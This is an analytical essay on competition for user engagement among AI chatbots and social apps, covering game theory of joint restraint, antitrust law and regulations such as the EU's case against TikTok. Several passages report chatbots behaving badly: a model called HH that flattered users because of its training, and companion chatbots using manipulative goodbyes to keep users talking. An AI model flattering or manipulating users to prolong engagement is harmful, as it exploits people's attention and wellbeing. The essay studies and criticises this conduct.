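Among general assistants, the one that people used most regularly, ChatGPT, lost market share. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share had fallen below 50% for the first time while Gemini gained. ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users, so it lost share mainly because its rivals grew faster. If engagement decided who won, ChatGPT should have gained on them.

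Moore and Moore's figures from late 2025 show how that could happen.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users as a share of monthly users | 36% | 21% |
| Desktop users still active after 12 months | 50% | 25% |
| Paying users still active after 12 months | 68% | 57% |
| Growth in desktop users over a year | 23% | 155% |
| Growth in paid subscriptions over a year | 155% | nearly 300% |

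ChatGPT did better on every measure of engagement and retention, but Gemini grew faster by both measures. At the time, Gemini had about 34 web users for every 100 of ChatGPT's. If both had kept growing at the desktop rates in the table for another year, Gemini would have had about 70 for every 100. ChatGPT's share of their combined users would have fallen from 75% to 59%, even without ChatGPT losing any users.

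Retention still matters. Half of ChatGPT's desktop users stayed for a year, and it would presumably have lost share faster if they hadn't. But its wide lead in engagement didn't stop a rival from catching up. Some of that lead may also reflect the rival's growth, because a fast-growing app has more users who are only trying it out.

New capabilities explain part of Gemini's growth. Google's image model Nano Banana brought 10 million new users to Gemini in its first week, and growth sped up in each of the last five months that Moore and Moore examined. ChatGPT had a similar surge in March 2025, when its image generator attracted a million users an hour at its peak. Like Sora's, these surges were partly due to novelty, but Gemini and ChatGPT had many other uses for people who had tried making a picture.

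Distribution probably helped too, since Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its browser, email and phones. But distribution isn't enough by itself. Moore and Moore found that only about 2% of Google Search's weekly users were using its AI Mode, and that Meta's enormous audience hadn't made the Meta AI app a serious rival to ChatGPT. They also thought Google had been slow to build AI into its main products, which makes it harder to attribute all of Gemini's growth in 2025 to distribution.

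Capability explains Claude's growth better than engagement does. Anthropic focused on people who use AI for technical work, and its coding tool Claude Code reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within six months. Anthropic's success with these users led OpenAI to move computing power away from Sora, a point The Decoder also emphasized in its summary of Sora's closure. Claude also gained users in early 2026 from the protest over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, so its growth is poor evidence that limiting engagement helps a product grow.

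AI firms have since competed increasingly on what their assistants can do. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* describes OpenAI's response to personal agents from Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. These agents carry out multi-step tasks for users. An agent that books a trip while its user does something else competes by saving time, although its maker may still want the user to return often.

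Moore and Moore also report that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another leading assistant. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. This is fairly strong evidence that most people use only one assistant. Ichihashi and Kim's model predicts that competition for such users drives out addictive design, but many ChatGPT users may never have compared it with another assistant. People who use only one assistant also still divide their leisure time among TikTok, Instagram and companion apps, so an assistant that tries to entertain them competes with those apps for a share of their time, which this prediction does not cover.

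None of these comparisons varies engagement while holding capability and distribution fixed. A firm could come much closer by offering the same assistant everywhere but, for a year, making it do less to keep users engaged in randomly chosen countries. Unlike an ordinary A/B test, this would give rivals time to notice and respond, and usage of rival products in those countries would show how much of the lost engagement they had picked up.

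## When competitors can agree to hold back

In most of these cases, each firm decided on its own how far to hold back. Rivals that spend money taking users' time from each other can sometimes earn more under a shared cap on addictive design. But each can earn even more by breaking the cap while the others keep to it. Without a law, a cap lasts only if firms expect to lose more from their rivals' response than they gain by cheating.

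### When a promise can last

In the earlier example, a user divides one evening between two services. Suppose a firm would earn 1 from the user's whole evening, and making its service addictive costs the firm 0.05.

| This firm | Its rival | This firm's profit | Its rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimizes | Restrains | 0.534 | 0.416 |
| Restrains | Optimizes | 0.416 | 0.534 |
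| Optimizes | Optimizes | 0.45 | 0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms chose only once, both would optimize, and each would spend 0.05 for nothing.

Real firms choose repeatedly, say every quarter. Each could then hold back until the other optimizes, and optimize forever after that. Whether this threat works depends on four numbers:

- *T* is a firm's quarterly profit if it optimizes while its rival restrains (0.534, or 0.5341 before rounding).
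- *R* is its profit if both restrain (0.50).
- *P* is its profit if both optimize (0.45).
- *δ*, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of profit next quarter is worth to the firm today. An impatient firm has a low *δ*, and so does one that may soon go out of business.

A firm that keeps its promise earns *R* every quarter. One that breaks it earns *T* once and *P* from then on. Keeping the promise pays if

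*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 0.0341/0.0841 ≈ 0.41

Almost any established firm is that patient, since a firm with a lower *δ* would value a dollar next quarter at less than 41 cents today. But patience only makes lasting restraint possible. If each firm expects the other to optimize, both will optimize forever, however patient they are.

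The threshold for *δ* also rises as addictive design gets cheaper. It is 1 − *c*/0.084, where *c* is the cost, so a fall in cost from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise it from 0.41 to 0.88. Cheap AI-generated content could therefore make a shared cap harder to sustain as well as less valuable. The threshold is also higher if the cheating firm makes its product more addictive. If the firm set addictiveness at 0.240, the most the user would tolerate, and the cost stayed at 0.05, the threshold would rise from 0.41 to 0.58.

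### Cheating that rivals can't see

So far, the rival notices cheating after one quarter. If it takes *L* quarters, the cheat earns *T* for all of them before profits fall to *P*, and the condition becomes

*δ*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) ≈ 0.41

| Quarters before the rival notices, *L* | Lowest *δ* at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.93 |

A firm with a *δ* of 0.95 would keep its promise even if cheating would go undetected for four years. A firm with a *δ* of 0.7 would cheat if it could go undetected for nine months. A startup running out of money or a manager with a target to hit may well be that impatient.

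If Instagram and its rivals agreed to hide like counts, anyone who opened the apps could spot a violation the same day. Training objectives are much harder to observe. The reward model sits on the firm's servers, and competitors see only the chatbot's replies. A warm reply might come from training for return visits, from a personality setting or just from good writing. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that some choices, like whether to foul a public pond, are both invisible and impossible to reveal (Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*). A firm that had stopped training for engagement would have trouble proving it without letting an outsider inspect its systems.

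A firm may not know what its training rewards. OpenAI worked out why HH flattered people only after releasing HH, so a firm could accidentally break a promise not to train for flattery.

A chatbot's behavior is easier to check. If a firm promised to stop using manipulative farewells but still used them 2% of the time, someone who tested 200 goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did, would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. The tactic is much harder to detect if the firm uses it only on certain users. If only 1% of accounts get the manipulative version, as in a small A/B test, someone who checks 20 accounts will miss it 82% of the time.

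Competitors can also watch each other's user numbers, but those rise for many innocent reasons, such as a popular new image model. Suppose there is a 5% chance each quarter that a firm mistakes its rival's success for cheating. If it then optimizes for engagement forever, the arrangement will last only five years on average, even if nobody cheats. A milder response, such as optimizing for a year and then trying again, would help the arrangement survive mistakes but would deter cheating less.

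### If each firm prefers to restrain when the other does

The problem changes if a firm that optimizes alone faces a backlash. A flattering chatbot doesn't stand out when every chatbot flatters its users, but people might ridicule it if it is the only one. Suppose the backlash lowers the firm's payoff by another 0.05. *T* then falls to 0.484, which is less than the 0.50 it earns by restraining. This makes it an assurance game, in which neither firm wants to break the promise alone, even if its rival would never find out.

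Both firms can still get stuck optimizing, because a firm that restrains alone earns 0.416 instead of 0.45. Let *q* be the probability that a firm gives to its rival restraining. It should restrain if

0.50*q* + 0.416(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.484*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be at least 0.68. So each firm has to be about two-thirds sure of the other, and public announcements can help by raising that confidence. Schelling argues that communication alone may be enough in such cases, because nobody has a reason to choose differently once everyone expects the better outcome. Heal and Kunreuther show that when choices reinforce each other in this way, it is possible to tip a group from a bad outcome to one that is better for everyone.

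It's unclear which game AI firms are playing. The backlash against HH came within days, which fits the assurance game. But users hardly seemed to mind the chatbot that promised one more thing before they left. So firms may find it easy to avoid crude tactics together but still be tempted by subtle ones.

### Hockey helmets

Schelling's main example of the gap between individual and collective choice came from ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury in 1969, one player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them", he said. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling wrote that viewers in Boston knew he still didn't. According to a 2005 column in the *Taipei Times*, players almost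 always favored a helmet rule when they voted in secret.

Many players went bareheaded because they thought a helmet would make them play worse. Each of them would have a reason to take it off even if everyone else kept theirs on, so a rule would need enforcement. Others were vain or feared ridicule, and that problem disappears once everyone wears a helmet. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Similarly, an AI firm that is the only one to report a fall in the time users spend on its product may look weak to investors, but it wouldn't if the whole industry reported the same.

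Schelling also asks how many people have to restrain themselves before they are better off than if no one did, and calls this number *k*. Suppose ten firms are all maximizing engagement. If one stops, it loses 6 in profit but raises each other firm's profit by 1, because they keep more of their users' time. If seven stopped, they would break even, since each would gain 6 from the other six. If eight stopped, each would gain 1 overall, so *k* is 8. But the two firms still maximizing engagement would each gain 8, and any of the eight restrained firms could raise its profit by 6 by starting again.

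In some cases, no group of competitors is large enough for its members to benefit from holding back together. Schelling's example is whaling, where enough unrestrained hunters can make restraint unprofitable for any number of others. Competition for attention could work the same way. If all the companion app companies agreed to stop pressuring users to stay, but those users spent the time on TikTok instead, the agreement wouldn't protect any of the companies. People who cut back on Facebook moved their time to many different activities, so an agreement among a few similar firms would probably leave out many of their competitors.

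### Limits on television advertising

American broadcasters jointly limited advertising for decades. Their trade group, the National Association of Broadcasters, enforced a Television Code from 1952. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the code's main advertising limits were caps on the minutes of ads and other non-program material per hour, the number of announcements in a row and the number of times a program could stop for them. The association's members included about 468 stations, at least 70% of all U.S. commercial television stations, according to the department's 1979 complaint.

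Compliance with the code was much easier to check than a promise about training objectives would be. Anyone with a television and a stopwatch could tell whether a station was complying, so *L* was close to zero.

Stations may also have profited from the limits. If they all cut their advertising by 10% and the scarcity raised prices by 15%, they would earn 3.5% more. The government objected that the code restricted the supply of advertising time. Fewer commercials also made television more pleasant to watch, so the limits might even have increased viewing. The code therefore shows that competitors can sustain restraint that is easy to see and possibly profitable, but it is much weaker evidence that they would sustain restraint that costs them money.

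The Justice Department sued in June 1979. In March 1982, Judge Harold Greene ruled one rule illegal *per se*, meaning that the court didn't need to consider whether it had any benefits. That rule stopped advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. Greene said the other rules would need a trial, but the two sides settled that July, so the court never decided whether the limits on advertising minutes were legal.

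The settlement prohibited the association from making rules about the quantity, length or placement of commercials. Each station could still set its own limits, and the stations could still lobby together for legislation. The case ended only the joint promise, which was what had assured each station that its rivals would hold back.

### The end of cigarette commercials

Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio from January 2, 1971, imposing a restraint that the firms might have struggled to agree on themselves. Although the ban was not voluntary, it shows what rivals may gain when they all give up the same way of competing. A 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive calls it "one of the neater examples of industry's using regulation for its own purposes".

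The argument is that commercials mostly moved smokers from one brand to another. If so, cigarette makers were in the same position as two firms that each spend 0.05 to end up with the same share of the evening. Findings differ on how much the ban helped them. Gallet (1999), in *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior*, found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, but had stimulated competition before it. This suggests that the ban weakened competition without reducing total demand, which would tend to raise profits.

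*Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) reports more mixed results. After the ban, buyers were more sensitive to price, which makes it harder for firms to charge more, but they were also more likely to keep buying the same brand, which protects established firms. The two studies leave the overall effect on profits uncertain. The companies also moved their advertising to print, so they can't have saved everything they had spent on commercials. The Senate had anticipated this, and according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, an amendment let regulators step in early if the switch to print was massive enough to be a "gross abuse". AI firms that agreed to drop one engaging feature could likewise put the money into another.

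The public didn't obviously benefit. Cigarette sales rose after the ban, as EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* notes, and anti-smoking messages went off the air along with the commercials. Another article from the Cato Institute argues that competition had once led cigarette makers to discuss the health effects of smoking in their ads. This hurt the industry as a whole but helped small firms win business from large ones. An agreement among chatbot makers could do similar damage if it prevented criticism of rivals' products, such as Anthropic's attack on the ads in ChatGPT. It would be better to limit the harmful design and still let firms advertise their products as healthier than their rivals'.

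### The Inspired Internet Pledge

The closest social platforms have come to a joint promise of this kind is much looser. In June 2023, Pinterest announced a commitment, developed with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, to make the internet safer and healthier, especially for young people (*The Inspired Internet Pledge*, 2023). Social Media Today reported that each signatory writes its own list of actions, which the lab publishes. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Inspired Internet Pledge* also provides for a yearly meeting to review progress and agree on new actions.

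Few of Pinterest's main competitors joined the Inspired Internet Pledge. According to Mediaweek's *WeAre8 signs Inspired Internet Pledge on World Mental Health Day*, Pinterest was the only other social media platform that had signed when the social app WeAre8 did. That left out Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Later participants include the chat platform Discord and the calendar app Saturn.

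The Digital Wellness Lab's reported results are mostly publications and events. Discord produced a guide to help adults understand how teenagers use its service, and Pinterest sponsored two conferences. These may be useful, but they don't show whether young people spent less time on the apps or felt better. Because each company chooses its own actions, there is no common measure that could show this, and it is hard to say what would count as cheating.

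Pinterest went further on its own. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, urged advertisers to stop spending with the company if it failed to keep its promises, as The Media Leader's *Pinterest stakes its business on solving mental health crisis* reported. A penalty like this can make a firm's restraint more credible. In the two-firm example, a firm gains only 0.034 by cheating, so it would have no reason to cheat if advertisers then cut their spending enough to reduce its profit by a bit more than 6%. But the advertisers would have to notice the cheating, and they may not want to punish a platform for keeping its users' attention.

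### What competition law allows

The pledge's looseness does have a legal advantage, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, generally lets firms restrain themselves individually but forbids them from agreeing to restrain trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but condemn some outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead writes about pauses in AI development, but an agreement to limit engagement would raise the same legal question.

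An agreement to limit the hours people spend on apps would look a lot like the Television Code. Shorter sessions leave less room for ads, so advertisers could complain that the firms had restricted the supply of ad space. An agreement to stop guilt-tripping users would probably be easier to defend, since it concerns a product's quality rather than how much people may use it.

Firms might argue that users would be better off, as they clearly would be in the two-firm example. But American courts are wary of the claim that competition is harmful. Felstead cites the case of an engineers' association that defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineers' work worse and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. An industry that blamed competition for addictive chatbots would be making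 a similar argument.

Felstead also identifies a conflict between making an agreement work and making it legal. Firms are more likely to hold back if they have to make commitments, let others verify them and face consequences for cheating. But these features also prove that the firms have an agreement, so anything they jointly set up to reduce *L* can help a plaintiff.

Even public statements carry some legal risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of three rivals publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, subscribers had sued all four companies, claiming they had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid AI services. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing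 down on its own. If their theory succeeds, offering to drop a feature provided rivals do the same will be riskier for a chatbot maker than dropping it alone.

The table ranks arrangements roughly from least to most legally risky. The first and last two follow Felstead's analysis of pauses, and the others are inferences from it.

| Arrangement | Would it expose cheating? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
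| One firm publicly promises to avoid manipulative goodbyes | Only if outsiders test the chatbot | Low |
| Firms use the same test for flattery and publish their scores | Yes, for the behavior tested | Fairly low if each decides alone how to respond |
| An independent body writes a voluntary standard | Yes, if someone checks compliance | Moderate, and higher if firms agree to enforce it |
| Each firm hires the same auditor, which can order changes | Yes, possibly including training | Moderate to high |
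| Rivals agree to a cap and penalties | Yes | High |

The cases in the middle of the table are the least certain. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of AI for safety. Most opposed a special exemption, but many wanted government guidance. One thought a standard-setting organization could work within existing law, while another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Sharing information isn't clearly legal either. The International Center for Law & Economics says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much the law let them share.

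Firms have had little official guidance to settle such doubts. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A firm can ask for an opinion on its own plans, but the answer can take months, according to Just Security.

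An antitrust exemption for joint restraint looks unlikely for now. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for one while also lobbying for regulation, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt some cooperation on AI security, but firms would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only for that purpose. An agreement to limit flattery or clingy goodbyes probably wouldn't qualify.

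But firms may be able to make some progress without an exemption. In the repeated game, they don't have to agree on anything, since each can hold back and watch what the other does. If an independent group regularly tested every chatbot for flattery and manipulative goodbyes, firms would notice cheating sooner. In the assurance game, good scores would also make each firm more confident that its rivals were holding back. Testing would work less well for training objectives, which outsiders can't test directly.

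Competitors can also jointly ask for a law that binds them all. The Television Code settlement expressly protected that right, and the subscribers suing the AI companies don't object to it.

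## Laws that restrain every competitor at once

A law can hold rivals to the same limit even if they don't trust each other. In the two-firm example, a firm gains 0.034 by optimizing for engagement, whether or not its rival does the same. If a law fined each firm 0.04 for optimizing, both would hold back, so neither would pay the fine and each would earn 0.50 instead of 0.45.

Such a law works only if it is enforced well. If the regulator caught only one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 0.136, about a quarter of the cheating firm's profit, to deter cheating. Regulators, like rivals, have trouble spotting violations when training objectives are hidden, although a regulator may be able to demand internal documents.

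### Who the law leaves out

A law that exempts one competitor leaves the others in the same position as firms that restrain themselves while a rival does not. Suppose three services compete for a user's evening, addictive design costs nothing, and a law bans it for all but one of them. The owner of the exempt service can then make it more addictive up to the point where the user would drop it.

| Services the law covers | Each covered service's share of the evening | Each exempt service's share | User's utility |
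|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | 0.705 |
| Two of three | 30% | 39% | 0.787 |
| All three | 33% | – | 0.850 |

The user gains even when the law exempts one firm, but each covered firm loses about 9% of its usage time to the exempt firm. The loss could be far larger if the user didn't foresee the harm, because nothing would stop the exempt firm from making its service more addictive.

Differences between countries' laws matter less if a firm can run a different version of its product in each country. A strict law in one country then doesn't hold the firm back elsewhere. The law still puts the firm at a disadvantage when residents can easily reach a foreign service that ignores it, or when the firm needs data from its users at home to compete abroad.

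### Limiting time instead of design

A regulator that can't judge how addictive services are could limit the total time people spend on them. Ichihashi and Kim call this a digital curfew. They find that it can make services less addictive, because firms make services addictive partly to lengthen total use, which a cap limits. But firms can still use addictiveness to take time from each other, so with two or more firms, no cap on total time brings addictiveness down to zero.

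A separate cap on each service can restrain competing firms, because a firm that already gets all the time the law allows can't gain more by being addictive. The table shows both kinds of cap in the earlier two-firm example, where attention is plentiful and each unit spent subtracts 0.5 from the user's payoff.

| Rule | Addictiveness | Total time used | User's net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.307 | 2.00 | 0 |
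| Total time capped at 1 | 0.163 | 1.00 | 0.072 |
| Total time capped at 0.54 (the best such cap) | 0.058 | 0.54 | 0.113 |
| Each service capped at 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.307 |

The separate caps let the user spend more than twice as much time as the best total cap does, yet leave the user much better off. They would also work for people who overlook the harm, because no design could get these users to spend more time than the caps allow. Under a total cap, firms could keep making their services more addictive to compete for these users' remaining minutes.

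Users can't make firms change a product's design by limiting their own use. Ichihashi and Kim show that when there are many users, one person's limit has no effect on a design made for everyone, so nobody sets a limit to change the design. People who set limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues cut their own use, but they gave Instagram no reason to change.

Choosing the cap is the hard part. A cap of 0.69 works in the example because the user would want to spend exactly that long on a harmless service. People differ, so a one-hour limit may allow someone too much time with a companion app while stopping someone else from finishing their homework.

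China has the best-known time limit. Since 2021, it has allowed online game companies to serve minors only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. This caps total gaming time, but games still compete for minors' attention because they are all open during the same hour. The limit doesn't cover chatbots. A Chinese system from 2007 was closer to a design rule. Ichihashi and Kim note that it made developers reduce or stop in-game rewards after a certain number of hours.

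David Zendle and colleagues, writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, examined more than 7 billion hours of play from around the time China introduced a looser limit in 2019, and found no fall in heavy gaming. Their data didn't record players' ages, so heavy gaming could have fallen among minors without showing up in the total. The 2021 rule is also much stricter, so the finding may not apply to it.

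### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The European Union has targeted design directly. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published in February, the European Commission objects to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, including at night, and change how it recommends videos. It considers TikTok's existing time limits too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the tiny effect of the passcode prompt in TikTok's own tests.

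Further preliminary findings followed in July, on protecting minors, and in November, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). The November findings, published in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, concern repeated videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". All three sets of findings are preliminary, so they haven't yet forced TikTok to change anything, and there is no effect on use to measure.

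*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover. If ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales that it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. In the two-firm example, 6% of the cheating firm's revenue is 0.035, barely more than the 0.034 it gains. One such fine would therefore cancel about one year of cheating, and the Commission opened this case in February 2024. The Commission's power to require changes probably matters more than the fine.

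The law binds all very large platforms, but the Commission enforces it case by case. If TikTok had to give up infinite scroll a year before Instagram and YouTube did, it would spend that year under a restriction its rivals didn't face. Isola thinks the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues that many leading platforms share the harmful design, and so calls for clear binding rules instead of quick fixes. Such rules would also be fairer to whichever firm the Commission investigated first.

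These duties should apply to AI-generated videos on TikTok as much as to filmed ones, because the duties concern the feed. They apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, but a chatbot that delays a user's goodbye by a minute would probably fall well short of that standard.

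### Juries in California

American courts are applying an older rule, that a company must take reasonable care not to injure people. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the first trial in Los Angeles, in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. In March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge denied a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

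In the second case, two teenagers blamed addictive design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026). This time every defendant settled. Meta settled during jury selection, which left only Snap, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap then settled too, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

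A $6 million award is about 13 minutes of Meta's revenue. But there are thousands of similar lawsuits, and 3,000 awards of that size would total $18 billion, roughly what Meta agreed to pay in its youth-safety settlement. Lawsuits on that scale could change what firms build.

Lawsuits are a blunt way to restrain competitors, however. A verdict establishes that a firm was careless without specifying which features it may keep, and a private settlement gives its rivals even less guidance. The plaintiffs concentrated on features such as autoplay because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post. A chatbot maker would find that protection harder to use because its own product writes the replies. Lawsuits could therefore reach chatbots more easily than the EU's platform rules do.

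### Australia's minimum age

Australia restricted who may have a social media account rather than how platforms are designed. Since December 10, 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) lists ten services that the regulator believed the law covered, none of them a dedicated chatbot: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A 16-year-old still gets the same infinite scroll, and a younger child can watch some of the same videos without logging in.

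The regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months afterward.

| Share of children who... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| had used Pinterest | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| had used BeReal | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
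| thought children without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Children's account ownership fell by a fifth, but their use of social media fell by only a twentieth. Half of the children who kept an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had listed themselves as 16 or older. The government has since accused Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube of breaking the law, according to SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches*.

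Some use seems to have moved to services outside the law. Children used Pinterest, BeReal, messaging apps and online games more often. But Holt (2026) notes in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the regulator found no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. This is a weak test of whether children would replace social media with chatbots, because most of them never lost social media.

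The survey had no comparison group, so other causes, such as the time of year, could explain some of the changes. A later study supports the same conclusion, though. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 105 had kept or created an account. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in early 2024.

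The last two rows of the table may be the most encouraging for the law's supporters. Banning a whole age group comes close to making everyone leave together, an outcome the average TikTok user in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would have paid for. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. If fewer children think they are missing out, later enforcement may meet less resistance.

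A ban on minors might also help adults. Banchio and colleagues suggest that it would raise the share of remaining users who take harm into account, which gives platforms more reason to hold back. In the earlier example from their model, the leading firm moderates its service once 45% of users are aware of the harm. Suppose 40% of users are aware of it and another 20% are minors who are not. Removing all the minors would raise the aware share to 50%, so the firm would moderate its service. Removing only a fifth of the minors would raise it to about 42%, which is still below the threshold.

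### Laws written for chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if users might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also try to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

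The law does little to limit engagement. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that part. The law still lets operators train chatbots to maximize return visits, and it doesn't bar chatbots from begging users to stay. Manipulative replies to a user's goodbye can work after five minutes of chat, long before any three-hour reminder would appear. The yearly reports that operators must file from July 2027 concern suicide prevention, so they won't show whether people use companion chatbots less.

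In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that come much closer to regulating engagement. The draft would bar firms from designing humanlike AI services to make users dependent or to replace their social contacts. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and companion services would have to let users leave when they ask.

The rule about leaving is the easiest of these to enforce, because outsiders can test how a chatbot responds to a goodbye. The rule about goals could also cover training, but it is easier to get around. OpenAI never set out to make HH flatter people. Similarly, a firm that trains on return visits could truthfully say that dependence was never its goal. A regulator would do better to ask which signals the firm rewards.

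### Small firms

Laws like these can protect the biggest companies from competition. Suppose age checks and audits cost $5 million a year. Meta takes in that much revenue in about 11 minutes, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of its revenue on them. Banchio and colleagues warn that moderation rules can also concentrate the market by making the leading platform good enough to keep all users.

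The usual reply is to spare small firms the heaviest duties, as the EU does, but this again leaves some competitors exempt. Ending the exemption once a firm grows large limits the danger, though a firm could still use addictive design to grow. It may be better to choose rules that cost little to follow. Letting users leave a conversation doesn't require an audit department, so a small companion app can do it as easily as OpenAI can.

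### Speech

A second objection is that feeds and chatbot replies are speech, which governments shouldn't control. Supporters reply that the laws regulate how a product works, not what anyone says. This reply is convincing for infinite scroll, but less so for the Commission's November findings, which depend partly on what the videos are about, or for a ban on flattery, which would restrict which opinions a chatbot can express.

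A California law restricts personalized feeds for minors. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. So a state may be unable to require the change that Instagram tested in Project Daisy, even though Meta can agree to a version of it in a settlement.

The law on chatbots is less settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. Australia's age limit also faces challenges, and EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that courts would hear them in November.

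### Deciding what is harmful

The hardest problem is that good and bad engagement look alike in the data. The Commission faults TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. But someone on holiday might open a translation app 40 times a day without any compulsion. A law that names features instead, such as infinite scroll, is clearer, but firms can get around it by inventing a substitute it doesn't mention.

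Lawmakers can still start with designs that override what users have plainly said they want, without settling every case. For example, they could bar chatbots from pressing users who have said goodbye to stay. This would stop a clear abuse without requiring lawmakers to define addiction, but it would do nothing about a chatbot so flattering that users don't want to leave. A time cap would limit that harm, but it would also cut off students who are still learning.

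## What this implies for AI laboratories' safety commitments

AI laboratories also promise to test powerful models before releasing them, and to delay or withhold any that seem too dangerous. Keeping such a promise takes time and money, so a careful laboratory may fall behind a careless one, much as a firm that doesn't maximize engagement may lose users to a rival that does. The firm can try to win those users back, but a laboratory that loses the race to build a very powerful AI may not get another chance. If the winner was careless, the harm to other people may also be permanent.

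### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

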